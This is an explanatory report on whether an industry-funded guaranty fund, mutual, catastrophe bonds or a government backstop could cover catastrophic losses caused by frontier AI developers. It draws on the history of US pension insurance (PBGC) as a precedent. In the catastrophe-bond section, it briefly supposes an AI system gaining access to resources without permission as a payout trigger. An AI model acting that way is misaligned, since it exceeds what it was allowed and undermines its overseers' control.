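# Could an industry-funded guaranty fund cover large AI harms without moral hazard?

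## What is a guaranty fund, and who would pay for a large AI loss today?

A guaranty fund is a pool of money that firms in an industry pay into to cover the claims a failed member cannot pay. When a US insurer goes bankrupt, a guaranty association in each state where it did business pays its customers' outstanding claims, up to a legal limit, and bills the insurers still operating there. Banks similarly pay for deposit insurance, and employers pay premiums to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the US agency that insures private defined-benefit pensions, which promise a set monthly sum for life. Several scholars and insurers have proposed a similar pool for losses that might be caused by frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

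Suppose ten demolition firms work in one city, and one of them knocks down the wrong building, doing $10 million of damage. The firm's insurer pays the policy limit of $2 million, the firm pays the $1 million it has and closes, and the building's owner is still $7 million short. A guaranty fund would cover that $7 million with money from the other nine firms, either from contributions made beforehand or from a charge after the accident (a retrospective assessment).

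A guaranty fund differs from ordinary insurance, which a firm buys to protect itself and which pays whether or not the firm is in financial trouble. The fund protects victims and pays only if the firm runs out of money.

The ten firms could also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It would sell each firm a policy, charge reckless firms more if it could identify them, and pay claims on solvent members as well as failed ones. American nuclear plant operators have a mutual, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that AI developers should form one. In practice, a mutual is similar to a guaranty fund, since the other firms end up paying in both cases. A government backstop is a promise to pay losses above what the private layers can cover, using money from outside the industry. Congress made one for terrorism in 2002, after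 insurers who had taken heavy losses on September 11 stopped offering terrorism cover or sharply limited it.

### Why pooling a loss is hard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a driver who has bought the full damage waiver on a rental car may squeeze into a parking space they would avoid in their own car. Insurers limit this with deductibles, inspections and higher premiums for customers who make claims. A guaranty fund needs similar measures, because otherwise careful firms would help pay for losses caused by a firm that skipped safety precautions.

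Adverse selection happens before anybody takes a risk. The riskiest customers are the most eager to buy cover, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart from the rest loses money on them. A dental plan that charges everyone the same price will attract people who already have toothache. The insurer then raises the price, and people with good teeth drop out.

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, reports a survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% wanted cover designed for AI risks, and demand was higher among firms with more exposure and worse past failures. The report describes this as a possible sign of adverse selection. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who face more risk want more insurance in any market.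 That does no harm as long as the insurer can see the risk and charge for it, but with AI the insurer often can't. A fund that every firm must join would at least stop the safe firms from leaving, though they would still subsidise the others.

A firm or person is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages they could owe. An uninsured driver with $2,000 in the bank who injures a cyclist may owe half a million dollars, but will pay only about $2,000. Being judgment-proof also weakens the incentive to take care. If the demolition firm from the earlier example has no insurance and is worth $1 million, it can never lose more than $1 million. A $50,000 survey that cuts the chance of demolishing the wrong building by one percentage point would save the city $100,000 on average (1% of $10 million), but would save the firm only $10,000. So the firm skips the survey, even though the city's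 expected savings are twice what it costs. Trout applies the same reasoning to AI companies, because a large enough catastrophe or a collapse in investors' confidence would leave them insolvent, and victims or taxpayers would cover the rest.

A correlated loss strikes many insured parties at once, so nobody can spread it among them. If a thousand houses each have a 1% chance per year of a fire that does $200,000 of damage, there will be about ten fires a year, and the total bill will be around $2 million and rarely above $4 million. If the same houses all sit beside one river, with a 1% chance per year of a flood that does $200,000 of damage to every house, the average yearly cost is still $2 million. But decades will typically pass without a flood, and then one will cost $200 million in a single night. An insurer collecting $2 million a year would need a century of premiums to pay for it.

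AI losses look more like flood losses, which hit many people at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), so one defect could hurt thousands of unrelated businesses in the same week. An industry fund would also have only a handful of large members, and an accident that ruined one of them might scare investors away from the others just as they had to pay their assessments.

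### Who pays now

If a widely used AI model failed and cost businesses and their customers several billion dollars, the first source of money would be the ordinary insurance those businesses already hold. Most of these policies predate generative AI and do not mention it, which insurers call "silent" cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using three categories: expressly covered, expressly excluded and silent. The silent category is large. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in policies not designed for them, as Rosanes reported in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

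In April 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites that figure and reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Some of the exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone would be enough to exclude the claim.

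Insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved, though. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply the one it obtained. A business with a standard policy may well have AI cover today and lose it at the next renewal.

CSIS also cites a table, which the Geneva Association adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, that sets 14 categories of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance. Of its 112 cells, 90 are marked "Excluded". Most cells would be empty for any kind of risk, because each line of insurance covers only certain losses. An employment policy, for example, isn't meant to pay for a patent suit. The number of exclusions therefore matters less than whether each risk has at least one policy that applies to it. Many do, including bodily injury, property damage, privacy breaches and discrimination in hiring, but some have none.

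Specialist AI policies could also pay for some losses. A few insurers and start-ups sell them, including Munich Re, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and in June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is more than enough for a firm whose chatbot misquotes a refund policy, but it would cover only a small fraction of a loss in the billions.

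So the injured businesses turn to the developer, but their contracts limit what they can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid it in the twelve months before the event. A company that spends $20,000 a year on the service and loses $3 million because of it can recover at most $20,000. CSIS finds comparable terms at Anthropic and other developers.

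Copyright and other intellectual property claims are an exception, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect customers against them. The promise does not extend to wrongful death, discrimination, fraud or cyberattacks. The caps may also be less uniform than the standard terms suggest. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 share prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse others without limit.

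A contract binds only the people who signed it, so a patient or bystander who never dealt with the developer can sue for the whole loss if they can show that the developer was legally responsible. The developer's insurance would cover only a small part of a large loss. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, through Aon. That would pay for at most 6% of a $5 billion loss. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets, said at the time that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies of this type.

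Anthropic is the only frontier developer known to have accepted a bill on this scale. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over copyright. *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) calls this the largest copyright settlement in history. Insurers probably paid a share and Anthropic the rest. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that "some" of the money would come from the company's own funds, and Sellers writes that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, which seems to be only partly right. The case is good evidence that cover runs out well before a loss reaches the billions. Because Anthropic could afford the remainder, the case doesn't show what happens when a developer can't.

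Anthropic expects the gap to be wider in a disaster. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company told investors its current policy may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could do. Anthropic also said that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). These warnings are weaker evidence than the $300 million figure for OpenAI, because companies going public have every reason to list whatever might go wrong, since shareholders can sue over a risk that the prospectus left out.

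OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored another option, setting up a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive makes a company set money aside, but unless it buys reinsurance from outsiders, all of that money still belongs to the company that caused the loss. The United States has no backstop designed for AI losses, and CSIS is among those urging Congress to prepare one. Victims bear any losses the developer can't pay, unless the government decides to cover them with taxpayers' money.

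### Are the fears exaggerated?

The insurance-law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that silent cover already exists and that insurers have started to offer small amounts of express AI cover. Cyber insurance began the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey also want courts and insurers to consider each category of AI liability separately, so that problems with one kind of claim don't make the others look uninsurable. An industry source notes in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that a doctor who uses AI, for example, still has a malpractice policy.

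Another point in their favour is that several of those raising the alarm make money from insurance. Trout works at AIUC, which insures AI agents and published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and Aon makes money by arranging cover. Rosanes notes that critics in the industry have made this complaint about AIUC's report.

The exclusions are the main difficulty for their view. A standard form available since January 2026 lets insurers exclude bodily injury and property damage involving generative AI from general liability policies, and Abraham and Sharkey use those claims as an example of a category that can be handled separately. How much this matters depends on how many insurers use the form. Time is another problem, because CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and AI is spreading faster than that.

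Even so, they may well be right about everyday losses. Trout and colleagues, who are much more worried, think express cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. But the cyber comparison stops being useful for extreme losses. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a single faulty software update, in the tens of billions of dollars, more than the entire American cyber insurance business brings in. A thriving market can therefore still be far too small to cover its largest losses. For losses that large, such as those from an attack on critical infrastructure or a biological weapon built with a model's help, Trout and colleagues expect ordinary insurance to fall short. They look instead to special institutions, possibly a developers' mutual with government backstops.

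A guaranty fund is meant to fill the same gap. It would pay once the developer's insurance and the developer's own money had both run out, so victims' compensation would no longer depend on how rich the company that harmed them was. The other developers would pay for this, which seems fairer than charging taxpayers. But each developer would then know that its competitors would bear part of the worst loss it could cause, which might make such a loss more likely.

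## What pooled funds have been proposed for AI?

No guaranty fund for AI exists yet, but legal scholars, insurers and think tanks have published several designs for pooling losses. They differ in who pays, whether they pay before or after a loss, what triggers a payout, and what developers get in return. Some are guaranty funds in the strict sense, and others are closer to ordinary insurance.

### Rival developers pay the shortfall

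Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state associations that pay claims when insurers fail.

Suppose an attacker uses a developer's model to shut down a regional power grid, and courts order the developer to pay $50 billion. The developer can pay only $20 billion, including its insurance. Under Friedman's proposal, the other developers would owe the remaining $30 billion, split according to how risky each one is, judged by factors such as computing power and AI revenue. A developer that accounted for half of the group's risk would pay $15 billion.

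Developers would owe nothing until a catastrophe happened, but they might want to prepare for the bill. Friedman suggests they could set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done for claims against their lawyers. The mutual could offer basic cover to members that met minimum safety standards, and more cover to members that exceeded them.

The simplest trigger is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay only after the responsible developer can no longer pay. But letting the developer fail could also cause harm. The developer might have been close to an important discovery in AI safety, and a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor might hire its staff and buy its assets. So Friedman also considers earlier triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer could pay, or a decision by a government agency. The rivals' money could then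 be a loan that the developer would repay over time.

In return, developers would mainly get legal permission to cooperate. Friedman would let lawmakers add an antitrust exemption so that competitors could agree on safety practices and outside audits without risking a collusion case. Each developer would also have a financial reason to monitor the others, which Friedman considers one of the scheme's main advantages.

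### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring the few companies at the frontier of AI to insure against specific kinds of catastrophe before any occur. Each company would need about $2 billion or more of liability cover. The policy could not exclude the disasters that insurers usually refuse to cover, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological and chemical weapons.

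Trout compares this with a looser rule that would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would probably compete to sell those policies, but they would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The biggest developers would not need to buy a policy, because they could use their captive insurers instead.

The stricter plan bars captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. If they were allowed, Google could use its own captive to meet the requirement, and no outside insurer would have a reason to inspect its safety practices. Smaller developers without a captive would then struggle to find insurance. Trout would also accept only insurers with a strong financial rating, such as an A or better from the rating agency AM Best.

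Insurers willing to sell a policy this large are hard to find. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. At that rate, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million, while a typical cyber policy of the same size would cost at most $1.5 million. Trout expects that, by default, insurers would not offer cover much beyond $500 million.

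Trout wants governments to solve this in two ways. They would encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. They would also threaten to set up a joint underwriting association, in which insurers have to cover a risk together. The association would charge more, so the threat would give developers a reason to form a mutual themselves.

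The insurance would pay whenever a developer was liable for a covered catastrophe, but only up to the policy limit. If a developer with $2 billion of cover caused $10 billion of damage, victims would depend on the developer's own money for the other $8 billion.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout had already drawn on the history of nuclear insurance to recommend compulsory cover for AI, arguing in part that a mandate removes adverse selection.

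### Layers of private and public money

A single pool may be too small for the worst losses, so some designs layer several sources of money, each of which starts to pay when the one below it runs out.

Stetler (2025) proposed three layers of coverage in *Reinsuring AI*. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, and an industry-run pool would absorb recurring but non-catastrophic losses. The federal government would provide reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against extreme events. Stetler's precedents include insurance for nuclear power, terrorism, crops and medical malpractice.

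The industry pool in Stetler's plan would handle fairly routine losses, so it might pay out often, while Trout's mutual could go for decades without a claim. Participating developers would get access to a stable insurance market with government support. In return, they would have to meet eligibility criteria that could change with the technology, which Stetler prefers to licensing or detailed regulation.

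In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues suggest a larger structure for catastrophic losses, combining a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop. Ordinary insurers would provide the first layer of cover. The possible liability rules include Friedman's shared liability, to compensate victims when damages would bankrupt the developer. The paper has 37 authors, including one who works at OpenAI and another at Anthropic, although being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

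Trout and colleagues think that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers and investors but not overwhelm them. Above that level, most of the money would have to come from governments. A government that promised the money in advance could ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or a share of the premiums. It could also help insurers set prices by giving them summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

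CSIS recommends a version of this structure to Congress, with rough figures that it attributes to Trout and colleagues. The responsible company or its insurer would pay about the first $500 million (the retention), then an industry pool in the low tens of billions would pay, then the federal government. These figures are only a guide, since Trout and colleagues call the proportions in their diagram illustrative. The $500 million is about the size of the first layer in the American nuclear scheme, which CSIS wants Congress to copy.

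If the industry's limit were $20 billion, the responsible company or its insurer would pay $500 million of an $8 billion loss, and the industry would pay the other $7.5 billion. If the loss were $60 billion, they would pay $20.5 billion in total, and the government would pay the remaining $39.5 billion.

In the nuclear scheme, members fund the industry's layer through retrospective assessments, which they pay after an accident. A mutual like the one Trout and colleagues describe would collect premiums beforehand. Both versions make developers pay before taxpayers do, but only the mutual would have money ready when a disaster happened.

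CSIS wants Congress to design the backstop now and put it into effect in stages, once a national database of AI incidents has produced some evidence about losses. It also wants the law to define in advance which AI model failures trigger the backstop, how large the total loss must be, and which official decides. A vague trigger can lead to disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers said the losses fell under an exclusion for acts of war. They settled with Merck in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

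### Selling the risk to investors

The main alternative to a pool is a catastrophe bond, which moves the loss to investors instead of to a company's competitors. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil proposed an AI version in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended.

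Investors want much more than their expected loss, especially for a risk that nobody knows how to measure. Reti and Weil guess that the expected loss would be 2% of the bond's value each year and that investors would want an extra four to six times that amount (8% to 12%), making the coupon 10% to 14%. On a $100 million bond, the developer would pay $10 million to $14 million a year to cover an expected yearly loss of $2 million.

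The bonds could provide only limited cover at first. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made the bonds compulsory. Safer developers would pay a lower coupon, based on an independent index of their safety practices.

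The bond also needs a trigger, and each option has a drawback. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would release the money quickly, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Using total AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes over which company was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless one's failures, much as they would in a fund. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it.

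Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to fall just as investors lost their money on bonds covering AI catastrophes. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

Trout and colleagues include catastrophe bonds in their structure but expect less from them. Catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. The bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors also know far less than developers about what a model might do, so someone would still have to assess the risk before the bonds could be sold.

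### Europe's debate about compensating victims

European proposals have mostly addressed the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside an AI system, which may keep an injured person from being compensated even if the company responsible could easily afford to pay. In a 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance, with a compensation fund for cases the insurance did not cover. Legal scholars have since explored a fund for AI systems in general.

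In one such design, companies that put high-risk AI systems on the European market would contribute to a fund that pays for physical and mental injuries the systems cause. A patient who became seriously ill because medical software missed a tumour could claim without proving that the software was defective. One official would decide simple claims, and a panel of three would decide complex ones. Courts would still handle claims for property damage and financial losses, and the fund might be able to recover its money from whoever was at fault.

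This fund would pay even when the company responsible was solvent, so it would not be a guaranty fund. It would give companies more certainty about what they might owe for injuries.

The European Union has not adopted a fund. The European Commission separately proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make AI lawsuits easier, but withdrew it in February 2025, citing a lack of agreement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Each country's own law therefore still governs claims that depend on proving fault. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends making a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system, so that victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

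### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who pays | Before or after the loss | What triggers payment | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability, from Friedman | The other frontier developers, according to their riskiness | After | A developer can't pay its damages, or the loss passes another set threshold | A possible antitrust exemption, and possibly a loan that keeps it in business |
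| Compulsory catastrophe cover, from Trout | Frontier developers, through a mutual or a joint underwriting association | Before, in premiums | The developer is liable for a named type of catastrophe | About $2 billion or more of cover |
| Three tiers, from Stetler | Private insurers, then an industry pool, then the federal government | Before, for the compulsory insurance | The pool covers recurring losses and the government covers extreme ones | A stable insurance market, without detailed regulation |
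| Combined structure, from Trout and colleagues | Insurers, a developers' mutual, bond investors and government | Before, for the mutual and the bonds | The loss exceeds what the layer below can pay | Cover for losses that ordinary insurers won't take on |
| Staged federal backstop, from CSIS | The responsible company or its insurer, then the industry, then the federal government | After, for the industry's layer | An official certifies an AI catastrophe above a set size | Federal money above the industry's limit |
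| European compensation fund | Companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market | Before, in contributions | A high-risk system injures someone | More certainty about liability for injuries |
| Catastrophe bonds, from AI Frontiers | Investors, in exchange for a yearly coupon | Before | A court award, a measurable event or a total for industry losses | Cover that doesn't depend on insurers or competitors |

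### Bills and official plans in 2026

Two American bills from 2026 would treat developers' liability for catastrophes in opposite ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. In Illinois, Senate Bill 3444 would protect them from civil lawsuits over events that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or do at least $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI has backed the Illinois bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

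To qualify for the protection, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and that it had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

These rules would affect any fund that pays a developer's unpaid damages. Friedman points out that shared liability would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable. If the developer in the power grid example met the Illinois conditions, it might owe nothing. Its rivals would then have no shortfall to pay, even though the damage would be just as large.

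In March 2026, four Chinese government agencies issued guidelines on insurance for priority technologies, including AI. CSIS reports that the guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance, with pilot zones around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area. The aim is to speed up the use of new technology. CSIS doesn't report whether AI developers would pay into the reserves.

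Leung and colleagues give several reasons why private pools and government backstops for AI have been slow to form. Mutual pools work best when members face similar risks, and a wider reinsurance pool would first need rules on which AI users belong in it. Catastrophe bonds lack an agreed measure of AI losses to use as a trigger. A government backstop could cover the largest losses but has the weakest political support in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one.

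## How does pension insurance work, and how did its fund go from deficit to surplus?

Evidence about how an AI fund might behave has to come from other industries. American pension insurance has run for more than fifty years, and its main fund has had both deep deficits and a very large surplus.

A defined-benefit pension promises a monthly sum that usually depends on the worker's salary and years of service. The employer pays into a plan over the years to cover the promise, and the plan is underfunded if its assets fall short of the benefits it owes.

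In December 1963 the carmaker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, and ended the pension plan for its hourly workers. This affected more than 8,500 people, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Built to Prevent Another Studebaker* (2026). The plan was badly underfunded, and many workers lost most or all of the pension they had earned. Supporters of pension reform cited the case for the next decade. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which created PBGC to insure plans like Studebaker's.

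### How the insurance works

PBGC insurance is compulsory for nearly every private employer that offers a defined-benefit pension with the usual tax advantages. Churches, small professional practices and a few others are exempt. Other employers can avoid it only by not offering such a pension.

In its *2025 Annual Report*, PBGC complains that it must insure against catastrophes without the tools that private insurers have. It cannot turn away a plan, offer it less cover or change its premium rate, which Congress sets.

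In 2026 an employer pays $111 a year for each person in the plan, plus $52 for every $1,000 by which the plan is underfunded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026). A plan with 1,000 members and a $5 million shortfall would cost its sponsor $371,000 a year. Until Congress added the charge for underfunding in 1988, a badly underfunded plan paid the same amount per person as a fully funded one.

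PBGC guarantees at most $93,477 a year to someone who starts drawing a pension at 65 from a plan that fails in 2026, and the limit is lower for people who retire earlier. It also phases in coverage of recent benefit increases over five years. Otherwise, a company close to bankruptcy could promise its workers much bigger pensions instead of a pay rise and leave the fund to pay for them.

Most pensioners never reach these limits. In a 2019 study of 500 failed plans, PBGC found that 84% of people received their full benefit, while the others lost 24% on average. Airline pilots, who had large pensions and often retired early, did much worse. About 90% of the pilots in the US Airways plan had their benefits cut.

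An employer can hand an underfunded plan to PBGC only if it is in serious financial trouble, which usually means bankruptcy. If the employer relies on bankruptcy to qualify, every other company in its control group must qualify too. These rules are a kind of exhaustion threshold, meant to keep the debt with the employer for as long as it can pay. PBGC can also end a plan itself to stop its own losses from growing.

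PBGC then takes over the plan's assets and debts. The 28 plans that failed in fiscal 2025 held about 56 cents on average for each dollar they owed, so PBGC has to find most of the rest elsewhere. It can demand the shortfall from the employer and its whole control group, but in a bankruptcy it usually has to share what is available with the other creditors. From 1975 to 2025 it recovered $8.1 billion of $55.8 billion in claims, or about 15%, according to PBGC's *Pension Insurance Data Tables 2024*.

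The rest comes from premiums and investment returns. Under ERISA, PBGC's insurance must support itself, and the "United States is not liable" for the agency's debts.

### Deficits, a surplus, and deeper deficits

PBGC runs two separately funded programmes. The larger one insures plans sponsored by a single employer. Its balance is its assets minus the present value of the pensions it expects to pay.

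| End of fiscal year | Balance | Premium per person | Total premiums that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | −$0.1 billion | $2.60 | $0.07 billion |
| 1990 | −$1.9 billion | $16 | $0.7 billion |
| 2000 | +$9.7 billion | $19 | $0.8 billion |
| 2005 | −$22.8 billion | $19 | $1.5 billion |
| 2012 | −$29.1 billion | $35 | $2.6 billion |
| 2018 | +$2.4 billion | $74 | $5.5 billion |
| 2025 | +$62.2 billion | $106 | $4.1 billion |

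The fund can keep making monthly payments for years while it is in deficit. At its lowest point, in 2012, it was $29.1 billion short, but it held $83 billion and paid out only $5.4 billion that year, so the shortfall wouldn't have mattered until decades later.

The balance also depends heavily on interest rates. To pay a pensioner $100 in 20 years, the fund needs about $38 today if its money earns 5% a year, but about $67 if it earns 2%. So when rates fall, PBGC's debts grow even if no company fails.

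The fund's deficits in the 1980s were smaller than the later ones, but the fund was smaller too. In 1985 it held less than half of what it owed. Premiums that year came to $82 million, while new claims over the five years from 1985 averaged about $340 million a year. Congress responded by raising the premium from $2.60 a person to $8.50 in 1986 and $16 in 1988.

In the late 1990s, share prices rose quickly, which increased the value of PBGC's investments and those of the plans it insured. Few large plans failed. The programme had its first surplus in 1996, which reached $9.7 billion by 2000.

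The surplus was gone by the end of 2002. Several large steel companies went bankrupt, including Bethlehem, LTV and National Steel, and the airlines US Airways and United then used bankruptcy to end their pension plans. From 2002 to 2005 PBGC took on $24.6 billion of unfunded pensions, more than three times the total for the previous 27 years, while collecting $4.6 billion in premiums. United's plans cost the fund $7.3 billion.

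Pension plan failures in a recession are an example of correlated losses. Falling share prices leave many plans underfunded at once, just as the companies that should cover the shortfalls run short of money. During the 2007–2009 recession, the number of plans PBGC took over rose from 82 in 2008 to 193 in 2009. One company, the car-parts maker Delphi, accounted for two thirds of the 2009 claims.

The balance then got worse even though failures became rarer. From 2010 to 2012 the fund collected $6.9 billion in premiums and took on only $2.7 billion in new claims, but its deficit grew by $8.1 billion. Very low interest rates are the most likely explanation.

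### How much of the recovery was luck?

Between 2012 and 2025, the fund's balance improved by $91.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *PBGC and Its Single-Employer Insurance Program's Surplus* (2025) attributes the growth of the surplus since 2018 mainly to better-than-expected investment returns and unexpected rises in interest rates. In 2022, for instance, the fund's assets shrank by $26 billion, but its debts shrank by $32 billion.

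The same paper points out that PBGC collected $54.3 billion in premiums over ten years and paid $60.3 billion in benefits. This doesn't show that premiums are unimportant, because most of those benefits went to people whose plans had failed years earlier, and PBGC had already counted what it owed them as a debt. Paying someone a $500 pension reduces the fund's cash by $500 and its debts by about the same amount, so it barely changes the balance, whereas new plan failures do change it.

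From 2013 to 2025 the fund collected $65.1 billion in premiums. According to PBGC's figures, new claims, after recoveries from employers, cost about $9.5 billion, and running costs were $6.6 billion. That leaves $49 billion, or slightly more than half of the improvement. The calculation is rough because PBGC sometimes records a loss in a different year from the one in which the plan ends, but it suggests that premiums mattered at least as much as markets.

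Congress chose to raise those premiums, and the charge for underfunding rose from $9 per $1,000 in 2013 to $52 in 2023. This half of the recovery looks like good design, though Congress also had a budget motive. Premiums count as federal revenue, so raising them can make a budget bill look cheaper, and lawmakers did this several times. Some employers complained that the increases had little to do with PBGC's needs.

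The low claims were partly luck. If plans had kept failing at the pace of 2002 to 2005, PBGC would have taken on about $80 billion of unfunded pensions over the 13 years, more than it collected in premiums. No wave of failures that large came, even during the pandemic.

There were also fewer pensions to insure. About 27% of private-sector workers were in single-employer defined-benefit plans in 1975, and about 5% were in 2023, according to GAO's *Retirement Plans*, a 2026 study from Congress's audit office. A healthy plan can leave PBGC by paying everyone what it owes them, often by buying them annuities from an insurer, and 2,121 plans did so in fiscal 2025. These exits are good for the departing workers, but because underfunded plans can't leave this way, the fund loses its safest premium-payers, as the dentist's insurer did in the earlier example. So far this hasn't hurt PBGC, because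 many of the weakest plans have already failed and those that remain are mostly well funded.

The programme gained $8 billion in the year to September 30, 2025, according to PBGC's newest results, published in January 2026. Its premiums that year were more than nine times the cost of plan failures. PBGC expects the programme to stay in surplus for the next decade in every scenario it modelled.

Employers' groups now want Congress to cut the premiums. The surplus in 2000 is a reason for caution, since it equaled 87% of what the fund owed, compared with 69% in 2025, and lasted only one more year. The risk of another deficit does seem smaller now, because PBGC estimates its exposure to companies that might plausibly fail at about $4 billion and keeps most of its money in bonds that should rise and fall in value along with its debts.

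### The programme that taxpayers rescued

PBGC's other programme covers multiemployer plans, in which many companies that bargain with the same union share one pension plan. These plans are common in trucking, construction and mining, and cover about 11 million people.

Each plan already works a little like a guaranty fund. If a trucking firm goes bankrupt, its drivers keep the pensions they earned, and the other firms in the plan may have to help pay for them. A firm that leaves owes a share of any shortfall, but the law limits its yearly payment and generally ends the payments after 20 years, so the remaining firms may have to cover the rest.

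PBGC steps in when the whole plan runs out of money. Its guarantee here is much less generous, with a limit of $12,870 a year for someone who worked for 30 years. The premium is also much lower, at $40 a person in 2026, and it doesn't depend on how underfunded the plan is. PBGC lends the failed plan money each year instead of taking it over, and before the rescue only one plan had ever paid a loan back.

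This programme was in surplus from 1982 to 2002. Its deficit rose from $8.3 billion in 2013 to $42.4 billion a year later, when PBGC concluded that several large plans were likely to run out of money. In 2019 it had $2.9 billion to cover $68 billion of expected costs, and PBGC predicted that the money would be gone by about 2026. Closing that gap would have taken about 150 years, even at 2025's premium income.

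Congress paid instead, through the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021. The act created Special Financial Assistance, which gives the most troubled plans enough money to pay full benefits through 2051. The plans don't have to repay it, and those that had already cut pensions could use it to restore them. The Congressional Research Service reports that by May 2026 PBGC had approved about $77.9 billion for 161 plans covering 1.8 million people, or around $43,000 a person. PBGC estimated the final cost at $74 billion to $91 billion.

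That is more than all the claims on the single-employer fund since 1975. The money came from general tax revenue, although under ERISA the government had never been liable for PBGC's debts. That rule is still in the law, so nobody can force the government to pay, but a later Congress can still choose to when more than a million people are about to lose their pensions. House Republicans Virginia Foxx and Rick Allen called the programme an "ill-conceived taxpayer-funded bailout".

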